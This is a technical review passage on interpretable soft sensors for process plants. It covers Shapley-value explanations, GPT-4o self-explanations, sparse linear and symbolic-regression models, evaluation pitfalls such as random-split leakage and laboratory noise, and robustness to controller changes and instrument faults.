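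Researchers have disagreed about which version is right. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming the inputs are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and developed ways to account for the correlations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for varying the inputs independently. Their opening example is a simpler version of the column, a model that returns its first input and ignores an identical second one. They point out that a user can change the numbers fed to a program separately, even if the quantities are linked in the real world, and that the question is how the program responds.

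Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether Shapley values should treat inputs as independent or respect their correlations depends on the purpose. They tried both versions on two problems. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's details by Shapley value and set the top-ranked ones to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent version's ranking, because the other version gave credit to details the model hardly used. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the version that respected correlations recovered more of the 40.

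An engineer who wants to know why a soft sensor gave a strange estimate is in the same position as the loan applicant. Someone searching plant records for the origin of a quality problem is closer to the biologist, although a correlated reading may not be a cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds causal information to the calculation. When two inputs share a common cause, as two thermometers on one tray do, its values match those calculated by treating the inputs as independent.

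Aas and colleagues also suggest reporting one total for a group of related inputs. The thermometers' total is 0.6 in every cell of the table, so the choice of version no longer matters, but the total doesn't show the individual values of 2.6 and −2.0.

The explanation also depends on the baseline. If an engineer compares today with yesterday, when the tray was equally hot, T1 contributes nothing to the difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between explanation methods to such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions. A soft sensor team could start by reporting the baseline and how it treated correlated inputs.

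### A refinery and a fermenter

The soft sensor in *Interpretable Industrial Soft Sensor Design Based on Informer and Shap* estimates a distillation temperature for a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks up heavy oil, at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, British Columbia. The model was trained on 80% of 58,719 samples from January 2019 to November 2022. It reads 24 time steps and forecasts the next six. Its RMSE on the test data was 1.92, compared with 3.62 for the best linear model and 7.00 for an LSTM.

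The developers explained the estimates with DeepSHAP, a faster way to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. Input 52PI250, a pressure gauge judging by its name, had the most influence, and 52FC231, apparently a flow controller, had the least. The developers take this ranking as support for the sensor, but they don't say whether a process engineer would expect that gauge to have the most influence. They also don't remove inputs or retrain the network to see whether the ranking holds, although the tests for attention weights would work just as well here.

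The paper says that the baseline is usually the training average, which may not suit the test period. A dummy model, which presumably always predicts that average, had an R² of −0.19 on the test data. That figure and the model's RMSE imply that the average temperature shifted by about 2.5 degrees between the training and test periods. With the training average as the baseline, an ordinary day in the test period would still have about 2.5 degrees to explain, and an operator might look for a disturbance that isn't there.

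Shapley values can also explain an alarm. *A Unified Multi-Scale TCN Framework for Batch Manufacturing Soft Sensing and Monitoring* (Yee and Zhao, 2026) uses one network to estimate product quality and detect faults in a simulated penicillin fermentation. The network takes 18 variables over ten time steps as input. One branch estimates the quality, and the other reconstructs the readings, with larger errors when they are abnormal. Once a laboratory result arrives, a score combines the reconstruction error with the error in the quality estimate.

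The system detected all eight test faults with no false alarms beforehand. The average delay was 17.5 time steps, compared with about 100 for a GRU, and an LSTM detected none. Yee and Zhao show a Shapley heatmap for one batch with a coolant flow fault. The largest contributions came from generated heat, heating and cooling signals, and temperature, which fits the fault.

This check is better than most because the true fault is known from the simulator's label. But it covers only one batch, and Yee and Zhao name at least eight of the 18 inputs as contributors, including oil flow and carbon dioxide. They explain pressure and carbon dioxide as later effects of poor cooling. A stronger test would be to hide the fault labels of all eight batches and ask an engineer to identify each fault from its heatmap.

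The heatmap also explains the alarm score, not the quality estimate. During the coolant fault, the estimate clearly differed from the true value. An operator using the soft sensor would want to know which input caused the error, and explaining the alarm doesn't necessarily show that.

### Should the model have been readable from the start?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against post-hoc explanation when mistakes have serious consequences. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any explanation that isn't equivalent to the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90% of cases, the user doesn't know whether a particular case is in the other 10%.

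An explanation can also match the predictions while using different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race, so an explanatory model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race, which the original model never used. In the column, a formula containing only T2 would perfectly reproduce a soft sensor that uses only T1, until one of the thermometers failed.

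Two of Rudin's other points apply to plants. People often have to combine a model's output with something they know that isn't in the data. If the column's pressure rises, an operator can correct the equation's estimate, because the equation has no pressure term, but can't easily tell whether a black box has already allowed for the change. And when a black box goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot both the original model and its explanation.

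The argument about faithfulness is stronger against LIME, which builds a substitute model, than against Shapley values. An exact Shapley value is the correct answer to a narrow question, but it leaves out a lot. For example, in the network whose estimate stops rising at T = 3, the temperature's Shapley value at T = 6 is 0.9. This suggests 0.15 points per degree, but one more degree would add nothing. Rudin suggests calling such results summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

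The case for post-hoc methods is that a plant can keep its most accurate model and still find faults in it. Rudin disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for data with meaningful inputs, as the next section discusses. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a fault in a classifier they had trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right for 94% of the test messages, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test accuracy did not reveal this problem, and the classifier would have failed on messages from other sources.

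A soft sensor could make the same kind of mistake by relying on a sample number that happened to rise with product quality. A Shapley value or a LIME slope would probably reveal this. A short equation probably would too, but the plant may already have a network in service or may not have found an accurate enough equation.

Like Rudin, Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They ask only that it be faithful near the prediction being explained. Such an explanation can help an engineer find faults, because the engineer can follow up anything suspicious by changing the input and watching the estimate. But it can't clear a model, since a sensible explanation of today's estimate doesn't show how the model will behave tomorrow. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for a soft sensor that controls a valve unsupervised,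 and weaker for one that the laboratory checks every shift.

### Explanations written by a language model

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation*, prompted GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to make each estimate and write the reasons for it. They did not train any model.

GPT-4o first chose the inputs from their names and from passages retrieved from technical documents, without any plant data. It kept 11 of 22 variables for a simulated penicillin fermentation and four of seven for a polypropylene reactor. The prompt for an estimate then contained:

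- a role (an experienced industrial data analyst) and a description of the process
- the ranking of the inputs, with reasons
- several past samples written out as text, each with its measured result
- the new sample, with instructions to reason step by step and return an estimate, a confidence score and an explanation

In the main test, the program searched 200 stored samples for the ones most similar to the new sample and used these as the examples. The table gives the errors with ten examples.

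| Method | Penicillin, MAE | Penicillin, RMSE | Polypropylene, MAE | Polypropylene, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.651 | 1.200 | 0.253 | 0.438 |
| Random forest | 1.204 | 2.115 | 0.302 | 0.431 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.452 | 2.439 | 0.322 | 0.447 |

GPT-4o did much better on penicillin. On polypropylene, where the target was the melt flow rate, its MAE was lower than the random forest's but its RMSE was slightly higher, so it probably made a few larger errors.

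The random forest was trained on only the same ten samples. A plant with 200 laboratory results would train the forest on all 200, but Tong and colleagues don't report that comparison. When every method got 20 randomly chosen samples instead, GPT-4o's MAE was 7% lower than the forest's on penicillin (3.254 against 3.513) and 22% lower on polypropylene.

The penicillin test was also easier than real use. The data came from three batches, and 200 samples spread over them is about one every three hours. The test samples seem to come from the same batches, so the stored samples would usually include a concentration measured an hour or two before or after each one, but a running plant would not yet have the later measurement.

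The written reasons are easy to follow. For one polypropylene sample, GPT-4o's explanation was that the hydrogen ratio was the same as in the first example and the other readings were close, so it gave that example's melt flow rate, 1.335. The laboratory value was 1.361.

But some of the details are wrong. In a penicillin example, the text places a pH of 6.508 within the range 6.4892 to 6.5049, when it is slightly above it. The polypropylene text calls the hydrogen ratio the most significant input, but Tong and colleagues' ranking puts reactor pressure first. The penicillin estimate was still good, at 19.50 against a true value of 19.67, so a good estimate doesn't guarantee a sound explanation.

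Tong and colleagues present these texts as examples and never test whether they match GPT-4o's computation. There is some reason to doubt that they do. The texts describe something close to a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past samples and predicts from their results, but an actual nearest-neighbour method had more than twice GPT-4o's error on penicillin with the same ten samples. GPT-4o may have chosen better neighbours and adjusted their values well, or the texts may leave out much of how it reached its predictions.

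In the closest thing to a test, Tong and colleagues removed the instructions to explain the estimate and score its confidence. With five examples, the MAE on penicillin rose from 0.905 to 1.117. They suggest that explaining encourages deeper reasoning, which is plausible because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones and the requested format puts the reasoning before the number. But the result shows only that asking for reasons and a score changes the estimate, and a written explanation can do that without describing the calculation accurately.

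A direct test would take little effort. For the polypropylene sample, one could change the first example's melt flow rate from 1.335 to 1.5 and run the model again. If the stated reason is right, the new estimate should be close to 1.5. One could also change an input described as unimportant and check that the estimate stays the same. Repeating this for a few hundred samples would show how often the stated reasons hold.

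GPT-4o has since been superseded, so its errors are little evidence of how well a current model would do. Accuracy already depended on the choice of model in 2025, when the MAE on penicillin was 2.132 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.798 with an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A more accurate model might also write more convincing reasons, which would make it harder to notice when the reasons don't match the calculation.

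Later work uses the language model differently. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) uses one to guide the correction of doubtful input measurements. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), locally run language models use a separate detector's decisions to explain whether a problem comes from the process, an instrument or the data path. Because the detector's decision is separate from the text, a program can check that the two agree, but agreement does not show that the detector was right.

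## How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Reviews of soft sensors usually describe a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Cao and colleagues rate linear methods such as PLS as highly interpretable but liable to oversimplify, deep networks as the best at modelling nonlinear behaviour but the hardest to interpret, and tree-based methods as somewhere in between. Evidence for this trade-off includes results from the multiphase flow rig, where the attention network KANS had less than half the error of PLS for air flow, though its lead was much smaller for water density.

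The counterclaim is that a dataset rarely singles out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

{f : RMSE(f) ≤ RMSE(best) + ε}

If we accept candidate equations for the column whose errors are within 0.01 percentage points of the lowest, both the 21-node formula (0.17) and the nine-node one (0.18) qualify. Rudin, who argued against explaining black boxes, reasons that when many models fall within such a margin, at least one is probably readable. But a search may not find that model, and a readable model can still be wrong. For example, the absurd sensor with 1.3T1 − 1.0T2 fitted the historical data exactly as well as the sensible ones.

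### When a simple model can keep up

A linear equation loses most accuracy where the process is strongly curved over the range in which the plant actually runs. Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors*, simulated this with pressure-compensated temperature (PCT), which converts a temperature reading to a reference pressure:

1/PCT = (R/H) ln(p/p₀) + 1/T

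Here T is the absolute temperature, p the pressure, p₀ the reference pressure, H the heat of vaporisation and R the gas constant. With their constants and T at 550 K, lowering the pressure by 1 pascal raises PCT by about 5 K if the pressure starts at 15 pascals, but by about 174 K if it starts at 1.4 pascals, so no straight line fits both changes. A linear sensor did well on data from one operating region, but its error more than doubled when the data came from two.

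Noise in the laboratory values reduces the advantage of a nonlinear model. In the same simulation, a simple neural network was clearly more accurate than the linear equation when the target contained little noise. The two were about equally accurate when the noise had a standard deviation of 50 K, or 6.7% of the average value.

The amount of data matters because every constant is estimated from it. Fitting 20 coefficients by least squares to 30 laboratory values roughly triples the expected squared error on new samples, compared with knowing the true coefficients. With 700 values, the increase is about 3%. Choosing a readable model should therefore reduce accuracy most on a strongly curved process with plentiful, accurate measurements, and very little on a column that operators hold near one set of conditions and sample once a shift.

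### Sparse linear sensors at a refinery

*Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) compared linear sensors at two units of the Slovnaft refinery. The first is a depropaniser, a column that separates three-carbon hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The sensors there estimated the main impurity in the bottom product, and the data comprised 11 candidate inputs and 181 laboratory values from more than two years. The second unit treats gasoil with hydrogen. Its sensors estimated the temperature at which 95% of the product has boiled off, and the data comprised 689 laboratory values and 30 candidate inputs, which the team picked from about 1,000 with operators' help.

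The refinery already had a soft sensor for each unit. The one for the depropaniser used three inputs, and the one for the gasoil unit used only a pressure-compensated temperature. The team fitted six alternatives, including ordinary least squares, which has no protection against overfitting. Principal component regression and PLS condense the inputs into a few combinations, but nearly every input still appears in the final equation. LASSO and subset selection remove some inputs altogether.

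LASSO does this by minimising

½ Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ|aⱼ|

where the aⱼ are the coefficients and λ sets the price of having them. If the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, LASSO moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ and drops any that would cross it. With λ = 0.05, coefficients of 0.30, −0.10 and 0.02 become 0.25, −0.05 and 0.

Subset selection decides which inputs a model includes. With 30 inputs there are too many combinations to try them all, so a solver has to rule out most of them untested. One version penalised the number of inputs, and the other chose the inputs that best predicted held-back parts of the training data.

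The team tested every sensor in two ways. First they trained on the earlier half of the data and tested on the later half. Then they split the data at random 50 times and averaged the results. The table gives the RMSE with the target scaled from 0 to 1.

| Sensor | Depropaniser, by time | Depropaniser, random | Gasoil, by time | Gasoil, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery's own | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
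| Least squares | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.184 | 0.086 |
| Principal components | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.087 |
| PLS | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.085 |
| LASSO | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Subset selection | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.190 | 0.086 |
| Subset selection, cross-validated | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.182 | 0.087 |

On the depropaniser, with the data split by time, the readable models lost almost no accuracy. Subset selection used four inputs and LASSO used five, and their errors were only 3% higher than that of principal component regression, which used all 11.

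On the gasoil unit, the refinery's one-input sensor beat five of its six rivals when the test data came from the later period. Principal component regression did better, but it used 24 inputs, and operators would have had to correct it after 85% of laboratory results, compared with 75% for the refinery's sensor. The five weaker rivals included the sparse methods, and one of these, subset selection, kept 15 inputs and had the largest error of all.

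The random split reverses this result. The refinery's sensor performs worse than all six alternatives, and PLS goes from 39% worse than the refinery's sensor to 19% better. The improvement of "up to 19 %" reported in the paper's abstract comes from the random split.

Mojto and colleagues used random splits to see what each method could do if the training data covered every operating condition. Some of the difference is therefore due to conditions that appeared only in the later half, and some may come from leakage. All the sensors are linear, so the study measures how much accuracy is lost by using fewer inputs, but provides little evidence of how much is lost by avoiding a black box.

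### How a random split leaks

Product quality and many plant readings drift slowly, so a sample tends to resemble the ones just before and after it. A random split puts many of these neighbours in the training data. Take six days on which the cooling water happened to warm up while the impurity rose, although the water has no effect on the product (the numbers are illustrative):

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
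|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water, °C | 14.0 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| Impurity, % | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Suppose a model estimates a day's impurity by averaging the impurities of the two training days with the closest water temperatures. If a random split puts days 2 and 5 in the test set, the model estimates 2.15% and 2.55%, with an RMSE of 0.05 points. If days 5 and 6 are the test set, the closest training days for both are days 3 and 4, so the model estimates 2.35% for each, with an RMSE of 0.30 points. The model used water temperature as a substitute for the date, which works only when the training data include days on either side of the test day.

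A flexible model can reproduce many such local levels, while a short equation can't, so random splits tend to exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The gasoil results fit this pattern. Changing from the time split to the random one lowered the error of the refinery's one-input sensor by 8% and that of the 15- or 16-input subset selection sensor by more than half. It is fairer to train on earlier data and test on later data, with a gap between them at least as long as the process's previous state continues to affect it.

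### Switching between two equations

A plant can keep linear equations on a curved process by using more than one of them. The 2023 study by Mojto and colleagues returned to the gasoil unit with sensors that switch between two linear equations. The column offers a simple example:

- y = 2.0 + 0.3T if T is below 3
- y = 2.9 if T is 3 or more

The two equations differ by 0.3T − 0.9, which is zero at T = 3, so the estimate doesn't jump there. If the second equation gave 3.1 at T = 3 instead, the estimate would jump by 0.2 points every time the tray crossed 3 degrees, and a controller would respond to a change that hadn't happened in the process.

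The team designed such sensors in three ways. The first sorts the training samples into two clusters, draws a boundary between them and fits an equation to each side, allowing the prediction to jump at the boundary. The second keeps the clusters but fits the boundary and both equations together, and requires the equations to agree at the boundary. In the third, the solver also assigns each sample to a side. This adds a yes-or-no variable for every training sample, so the method can handle only tens or hundreds of samples.

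There were 621 laboratory values and 35 candidate inputs. The team divided the data at random, apparently once, and tested on 310 samples.

| Sensor | Inputs | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 31 | 0.145 |
| Principal components | 35 | 0.105 |
| Neural network | 35 | 0.105 |
| Refinery's own | 1 | 0.100 |
| LASSO | 13 | 0.097 |
| Subset selection | 2 | 0.095 |
| Two equations, jumps allowed | 1 | 0.094 |
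| Two equations, jumps allowed | 2 | 0.092 |
| Two equations, continuous | 2 | 0.133 |
| Two equations, continuous, solver assigns samples | 2 | 0.098 |

The best sensor is also one of the easiest to read. It has two inputs, the refinery's own input and the opening of a valve on the heating supply, and its error is 8% below that of the refinery's sensor. But the error of a single equation with the same two inputs is already 5% below. Switching between equations lowered the error from 0.100 to 0.094 with one input, and only from 0.095 to 0.092 with two. The gap of 0.003 could easily be chance, because an RMSE of 0.1 from 310 samples has a standard error of about 0.004, and testing all the sensors on the same samples makes comparisons only somewhat more precise.

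Making the sensor continuous reduced its accuracy. With the second input, the continuous sensor based on clusters had a larger error than a single equation. Adding that input raised even its training error, from 0.109 to 0.130. An extra input can't worsen a pure least-squares fit, so the requirement to follow the clusters probably outweighed accuracy in the fitting.

The neural network in this table is hardly a black box. It has no hidden layer, so it only adds up the weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function:

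ŷ = tanh(a₀ + a₁m₁ + … + a₃₅m₃₅)

An engineer can read the sign of each input's effect from its coefficient. Cross-validation chose this structure, perhaps because 311 training samples were too few to train a larger network. But it also chose this structure for the PCT simulation, where a few hidden nodes should have been able to fit a smooth function of two inputs. The results therefore don't show that linear sensors can match a well-designed network.

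The two refinery studies also show how unstable such rankings are. In the 2021 study, which averaged results over 50 random splits, least squares did as well as any other method on the gasoil unit, and the refinery's own sensor came last. In the 2023 study, least squares had the largest error of the single-equation sensors, and the refinery's sensor beat three of the other five. The candidate inputs and data preparation had also changed, so the split may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

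### An equation against several black boxes

*Robust Data-Driven Soft Sensors for Online Monitoring of Volatile Fatty Acids* (2020) compares symbolic regression with more flexible models for anaerobic digestion, in which microbes turn sewage sludge into biogas. Volatile fatty acids are an intermediate product, and if they build up, the digestion fails. All the data came from a simulator. The training set was 1,252 samples from days 245 to 450, and the test set covered days 451 to 609.

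Linear regression had an R² of 0.97 on the test data with the simulator's standard feed, so a complex model was unnecessary. When the developers varied the feed at random to make the process less linear, the regression's R² fell to between 0.51 and 0.84, depending on the inputs.

On the harder data, the most readable model, an equation from genetic programming, was also the most accurate. Its RMSE was 0.4% of the target's range, compared with 1.7% and 1.9% for two kinds of neural network, 3.9% for a support vector machine and 34% for a random forest.

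This case favours an equation because a simulator calculates its outputs from formulas, so a search has a good chance of finding something close to them. The developers also smoothed away much of the noise the simulator adds. They describe the work as a preliminary study that needs repeating with real data.

The random forest was also at a disadvantage because the developers limited each tree to at most 30 end nodes, and the version they selected had 20. Its R² was only 0.75 on the training data, which a forest with larger trees would normally fit much more closely. The 34% error is therefore a poor guide to what random forests can do, although trees have trouble predicting targets outside the training range.

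The winning equation is not short. It has ten terms in four inputs, and pH appears in four of them. But an engineer can still check it. The slope with respect to pH is

−295.38 + 38.90 pH − 441.87√N − 2670.07 C N exp(1.60C)

where N is the ammonia concentration and C the carbon dioxide fraction. Below a pH of about 7.6, the slope is negative whatever the other readings are. This is the right sign, because a more acidic digester should contain more acid.

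There is less evidence from working plants. In *An industrial implementation of a C4 hydrocarbon soft sensor*, Botha and Craig (2021) installed two sensors on a debutaniser, one based on a shortcut equation for distillation and the other on a random forest. Both performed well. Only the equation needed refitting after maintenance, but the forest used more reliable measurements. Botha and Craig conclude that the choice depends on which measurements a plant has and how reliable they are.

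Similar evidence comes from outside the process industries. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with* (2025) applies symbolic regression to predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death. On five real datasets, its formulas were about as accurate as black-box models.

### Two shared datasets

Many soft sensor papers use the same two public datasets, so their errors look comparable. *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024) describes both. The debutaniser dataset has 2,394 records, with seven inputs for predicting the butane content of the bottom product. The other dataset comes from a sulfur recovery unit, which cleans acid gas. It has 10,080 records, with five inputs for predicting the concentrations of hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide.

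These datasets are well suited to comparing symbolic regression with deep networks, but no such comparison seems to have been published. Papers that use the datasets typically compare a new network with older networks and a linear method. On the sulfur data, for example, *TMoE-P* (2023) compares its network with PLS, several autoencoders and three LSTMs.

Another weakness of the debutaniser results is that the models use recent butane values as inputs, which a running plant might not have in time. *Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks for Temporal Data Analytics* (2024) gives the usual list of inputs, which includes the four previous butane values. *Fuzzy Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks for Industrial Data Analytics* (2024) and *Deep Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks for Modelling Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (2024) use a shorter list that keeps the most recent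 one. The records are six minutes apart, but the butane measurement arrives about 45 minutes late, according to *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019). If the dataset has been corrected for this delay, the latest value available in a running plant would be eight records old. If it lists each value when it arrived, the previous one is available, but the model is then estimating the butane content of what left the column about 45 minutes earlier.

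Giving models a recent value of the target as an input can hide almost any difference between them. If the correlation between neighbouring butane values is 0.99 and weakens by the same factor with each further step, repeating the previous value gives an R² of 0.98, and repeating the value from eight records earlier gives 0.85. A paper that reports 0.98 for a new network should therefore also report the R² from repeating earlier values on the same data.

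The sulfur data are better in this respect. *Semi-supervised Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2022) points out that their usual inputs are only current and past process readings.

### Picking winners by luck

Developers often try many models and report the one with the lowest test error. Suppose 20 sensors are equally good, with a true RMSE of 0.18, and the test set has 50 samples. Each measured RMSE has a standard error of about 0.018. If the sensors' errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured RMSEs will average about 0.146, which is 19% below the true value. Real sensors make similar errors on the same samples, so the effect is usually smaller, but it favours the method whose developers tried the most versions.

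The remedy is to make modelling choices on one set of data and report the error on another. The digestion study appears to have used the same validation period to choose the inputs for its black-box models and to compare the final models. Mojto and colleagues chose one of three criteria for subset selection because it gave the best results, but don't say whether those results came from the test data.

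Retraining a network from different random starting values also changes its error. *Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks with Incremental Blocks* (2024) reports the spread over repeated runs on a simulated system. One version of its new network had a normalised error of 0.036 ± 0.007, and the older network 0.040 ± 0.001. If those spreads are standard deviations and the errors are roughly normal, the new network would have the higher error in almost three in ten comparisons based on a single run of each.

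### Gains smaller than the laboratory error

Every RMSE in these comparisons includes the error of the laboratory as well as that of the sensor. If the two are independent, they combine as

measured RMSE ≈ √(e² + s²)

where e is the sensor's typical error against the true value and s is the standard deviation of the laboratory's errors. Laboratories usually state a repeatability r, the difference that two tests of the same sample by the same person on the same equipment should exceed only one time in 20. For normally distributed errors, r is about 2.8s.

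Suppose s is 0.10 percentage points for the column's impurity, so r is 0.28. The nine-node equation's measured RMSE of 0.18 then corresponds to a true error of 0.150, and the 21-node equation's 0.17 to a true error of 0.137. The longer equation is more accurate by about 0.01 points, but two laboratory tests of the same bottle can easily differ by 0.1. No operator would notice the improvement, and it could hardly justify a smaller safety margin.

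Laboratory noise can also hide an important difference in accuracy between sensors. With the same s, a perfect sensor would have a measured RMSE of 0.10, and a sensor with a true error of 0.10 would have 0.14. When measured errors are close to s, as they were in the viscosity study, a developer learns more by testing each sample several times and averaging the results than by trying another model.

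Few of these comparisons report how closely the laboratory can repeat its own measurements. The refinery errors are given on a scale from 0 to 1 because the data are confidential. If the gasoil target ranged over 40 °C, adding a second equation to the two-input sensor would have improved the estimate by 0.12 °C, and the best sensor would have beaten the refinery's own by 0.32 °C. Whether either gain is useful depends on the repeatability of the laboratory's distillation test, which the published results don't include.

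## Does a readable model keep working when the process changes?

A low test error shows only that a soft sensor works while the plant runs as it did during data collection. Later, feedstocks change, engineers retune controllers and thermometers fail, and any of these can make a short equation inaccurate as easily as it can a neural network. But an engineer can often see in advance where the equation is likely to fail, and has fewer parameters to refit afterwards.

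### How a controller reverses a sign

Suppose the column's impurity y depends on the reflux R and on a disturbance D that no instrument measures, such as extra heavy component in the feed (the numbers are illustrative):

y = 2 + 0.5D − 0.1R

A controller reacts to the effects of D elsewhere in the column, and the result is R = 4D. When D is 0, 1 and 2, the reflux is 0, 4 and 8 tonnes per hour above normal, and the impurity is 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%. The plant records only R and y. Since D = R/4, the historical data follow this equation exactly:

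y = 2 + 0.125R − 0.1R = 2 + 0.025R

Reflux lowers the impurity, but in the data the two rise together because the controller adds reflux when the feed is bad, though not quite enough to cancel the feed's effect. The equation's estimates are perfect as long as the controller stays the same, so testing it on later data from the same controller would not reveal that it has the effect of reflux backwards.

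The estimate is wrong when R changes for another reason. If an operator adds 4 tonnes per hour of reflux on a normal day, the impurity falls to 1.6% while the estimate rises to 2.1%. The problem is worse if the estimate controls the reflux valve, because each addition would raise the estimate and the controller could keep adding reflux until the valve was fully open.

Box and MacGregor warned as early as 1974, in *The Analysis of Closed-Loop Dynamic-Stochastic Systems*, that standard methods can give incorrect models if a controller was running while the data were collected. In *Quality Quandaries* (1996), Box added that a regression on data a plant happened to record may predict well and still be "totally misleading" about causes.

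An engineer who knows that reflux purifies the product would question the plus sign in 2 + 0.025R. The next step is to raise the reflux by 2 tonnes per hour while the feed is steady and see whether the impurity falls by 0.2 points. A few repetitions at random times would average out changes in the feed. More data from normal operation wouldn't help, even with a new instrument for D, because D and R always move together, like the column's two thermometers. Forcing the search to return a negative or zero slope wouldn't help either, because the best fit under that rule is a slope of zero, so the search would drop R and predict a constant.

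If the controller had set R = 6D, the historical slope would be 0.5/6 − 0.1, or about −0.017. This slope would pass a sign check even though it is only one-sixth of the true size.

A neural network would learn the same false relationship from these records, with the same low test error, but it would have no +0.025 coefficient for anyone to notice. Shapley values could expose the relationship by giving a reflux of 8 a contribution of +0.2, but someone has to calculate them. With 30 inputs, either a neural network or a linear equation could also spread the effect over several tray temperatures that respond to reflux, making it harder to notice.

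### When a thermometer fails

These two soft sensors agree whenever the two thermometers on the tray agree:

- y = 2 + 0.3T1 − 0.1R
- y = 2 + 0.9T1 − 0.6T2 − 0.1R

When both thermometers read 2 degrees above normal and R = 0, both equations give 2.6%. If T2 then fails and reads 3 degrees below normal, the equation without T2 still gives 2.6%, but the other gives 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 5.6%.

In a linear equation, an instrument's error changes the estimate by that error times the instrument's coefficient, here −5 × −0.6 = +3 points. An engineer can therefore calculate the effect of a fault before it happens, and might reject the equation with −0.6T2 for that reason alone. If T1 read 5 degrees low instead, even the simpler equation's estimate would be 1.5 points too low, though the other equation's would be off by 4.5.

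In a network, the effect of a failed instrument depends on all the other readings, so developers have to test failures one by one. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, tested seven black-box models that estimate the concentration of slurry leaving a mineral thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of water. On normal runs, a sequence network called Mamba had the smallest mean absolute error, 0.019 in the study's units, and the tree-based XGBoost had 0.047. Mamba's average error rose to 3.4 and XGBoost's to 0.051 when a pressure gauge was biased, a flow meter was wrongly scaled or a pressure signal was delayed. A developer who chose by error on normal runs would therefore have picked Mamba, which was much less accurate under these faults. The results don't show which readings XGBoost relied on, which a developer could see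 in an equation.

### Refitting an equation, retraining a network

A new feedstock can make a soft sensor inaccurate even when every instrument reads correctly. Suppose a new feed contains a light component that lowers the tray temperature by 1 degree at any given impurity. The correct equation is now y = 2.3 + 0.3T − 0.1R, in which only the constant has changed. An engineer can estimate the change by averaging the differences between the laboratory results and the soft sensor's estimates. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.18 points, nine samples, taken once per shift over three days, give the new constant with a standard error of 0.06.

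Nine samples can't determine the 61 constants of a network with four inputs and ten hidden nodes. Developers can retrain the network on a mix of old and new data, or retrain only the last layer, which has 11 constants. They can also keep the network as it is and add 0.3 to its output, which for this feedstock would work as well as refitting the equation. A change that needs only a constant correction is therefore not a reason to choose a readable model.

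Refitting slopes takes more care. If the tray temperature varied by only a quarter of a degree during those three days, the standard error of its coefficient would be about 0.24, nearly as large as the coefficient, 0.3. An engineer can see this large error and keep the old slope.

The equation is more useful when the controls change. If someone retunes the column's controller from R = 4D to R = 6D, refitting changes the reflux coefficient from +0.025 to −0.017. Because the column itself has not changed, the change of sign is good evidence that the coefficient described the controller. Retraining a network would fit the new data just as well, but its 61 new parameters would not give the engineer this evidence.

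Dow refitted its equations about once a quarter. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests daily or weekly retraining for slow drift, or retraining when a warning measure stays above its limit for several consecutive periods. The measure can be the sensor's recent error, which depends on laboratory results, or a statistic that detects a shift in the inputs. The shift statistic doesn't need laboratory results, but it would miss a change in the product that leaves the inputs unchanged.

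A plant can also use an ensemble of models and adjust each model's weight, as *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) describes. It can add a model when new conditions appear and retire an old one by setting its weight to zero. The review reports superior performance for these ensembles but lists their added complexity as a drawback.

None of these methods works well when a change leaves hardly any trace in the inputs. Zong and colleagues tested seven such changes, including a failure in the dosing of flocculant, the chemical that makes the solids clump together. The seven models' errors rose from between 0.02 and 0.40 on normal runs to between 22.8 and 24.4 after the changes. Such different models probably failed by similar amounts because the inputs lacked the information they needed. If so, a readable equation with the same inputs would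 fail too, though the study didn't include one.

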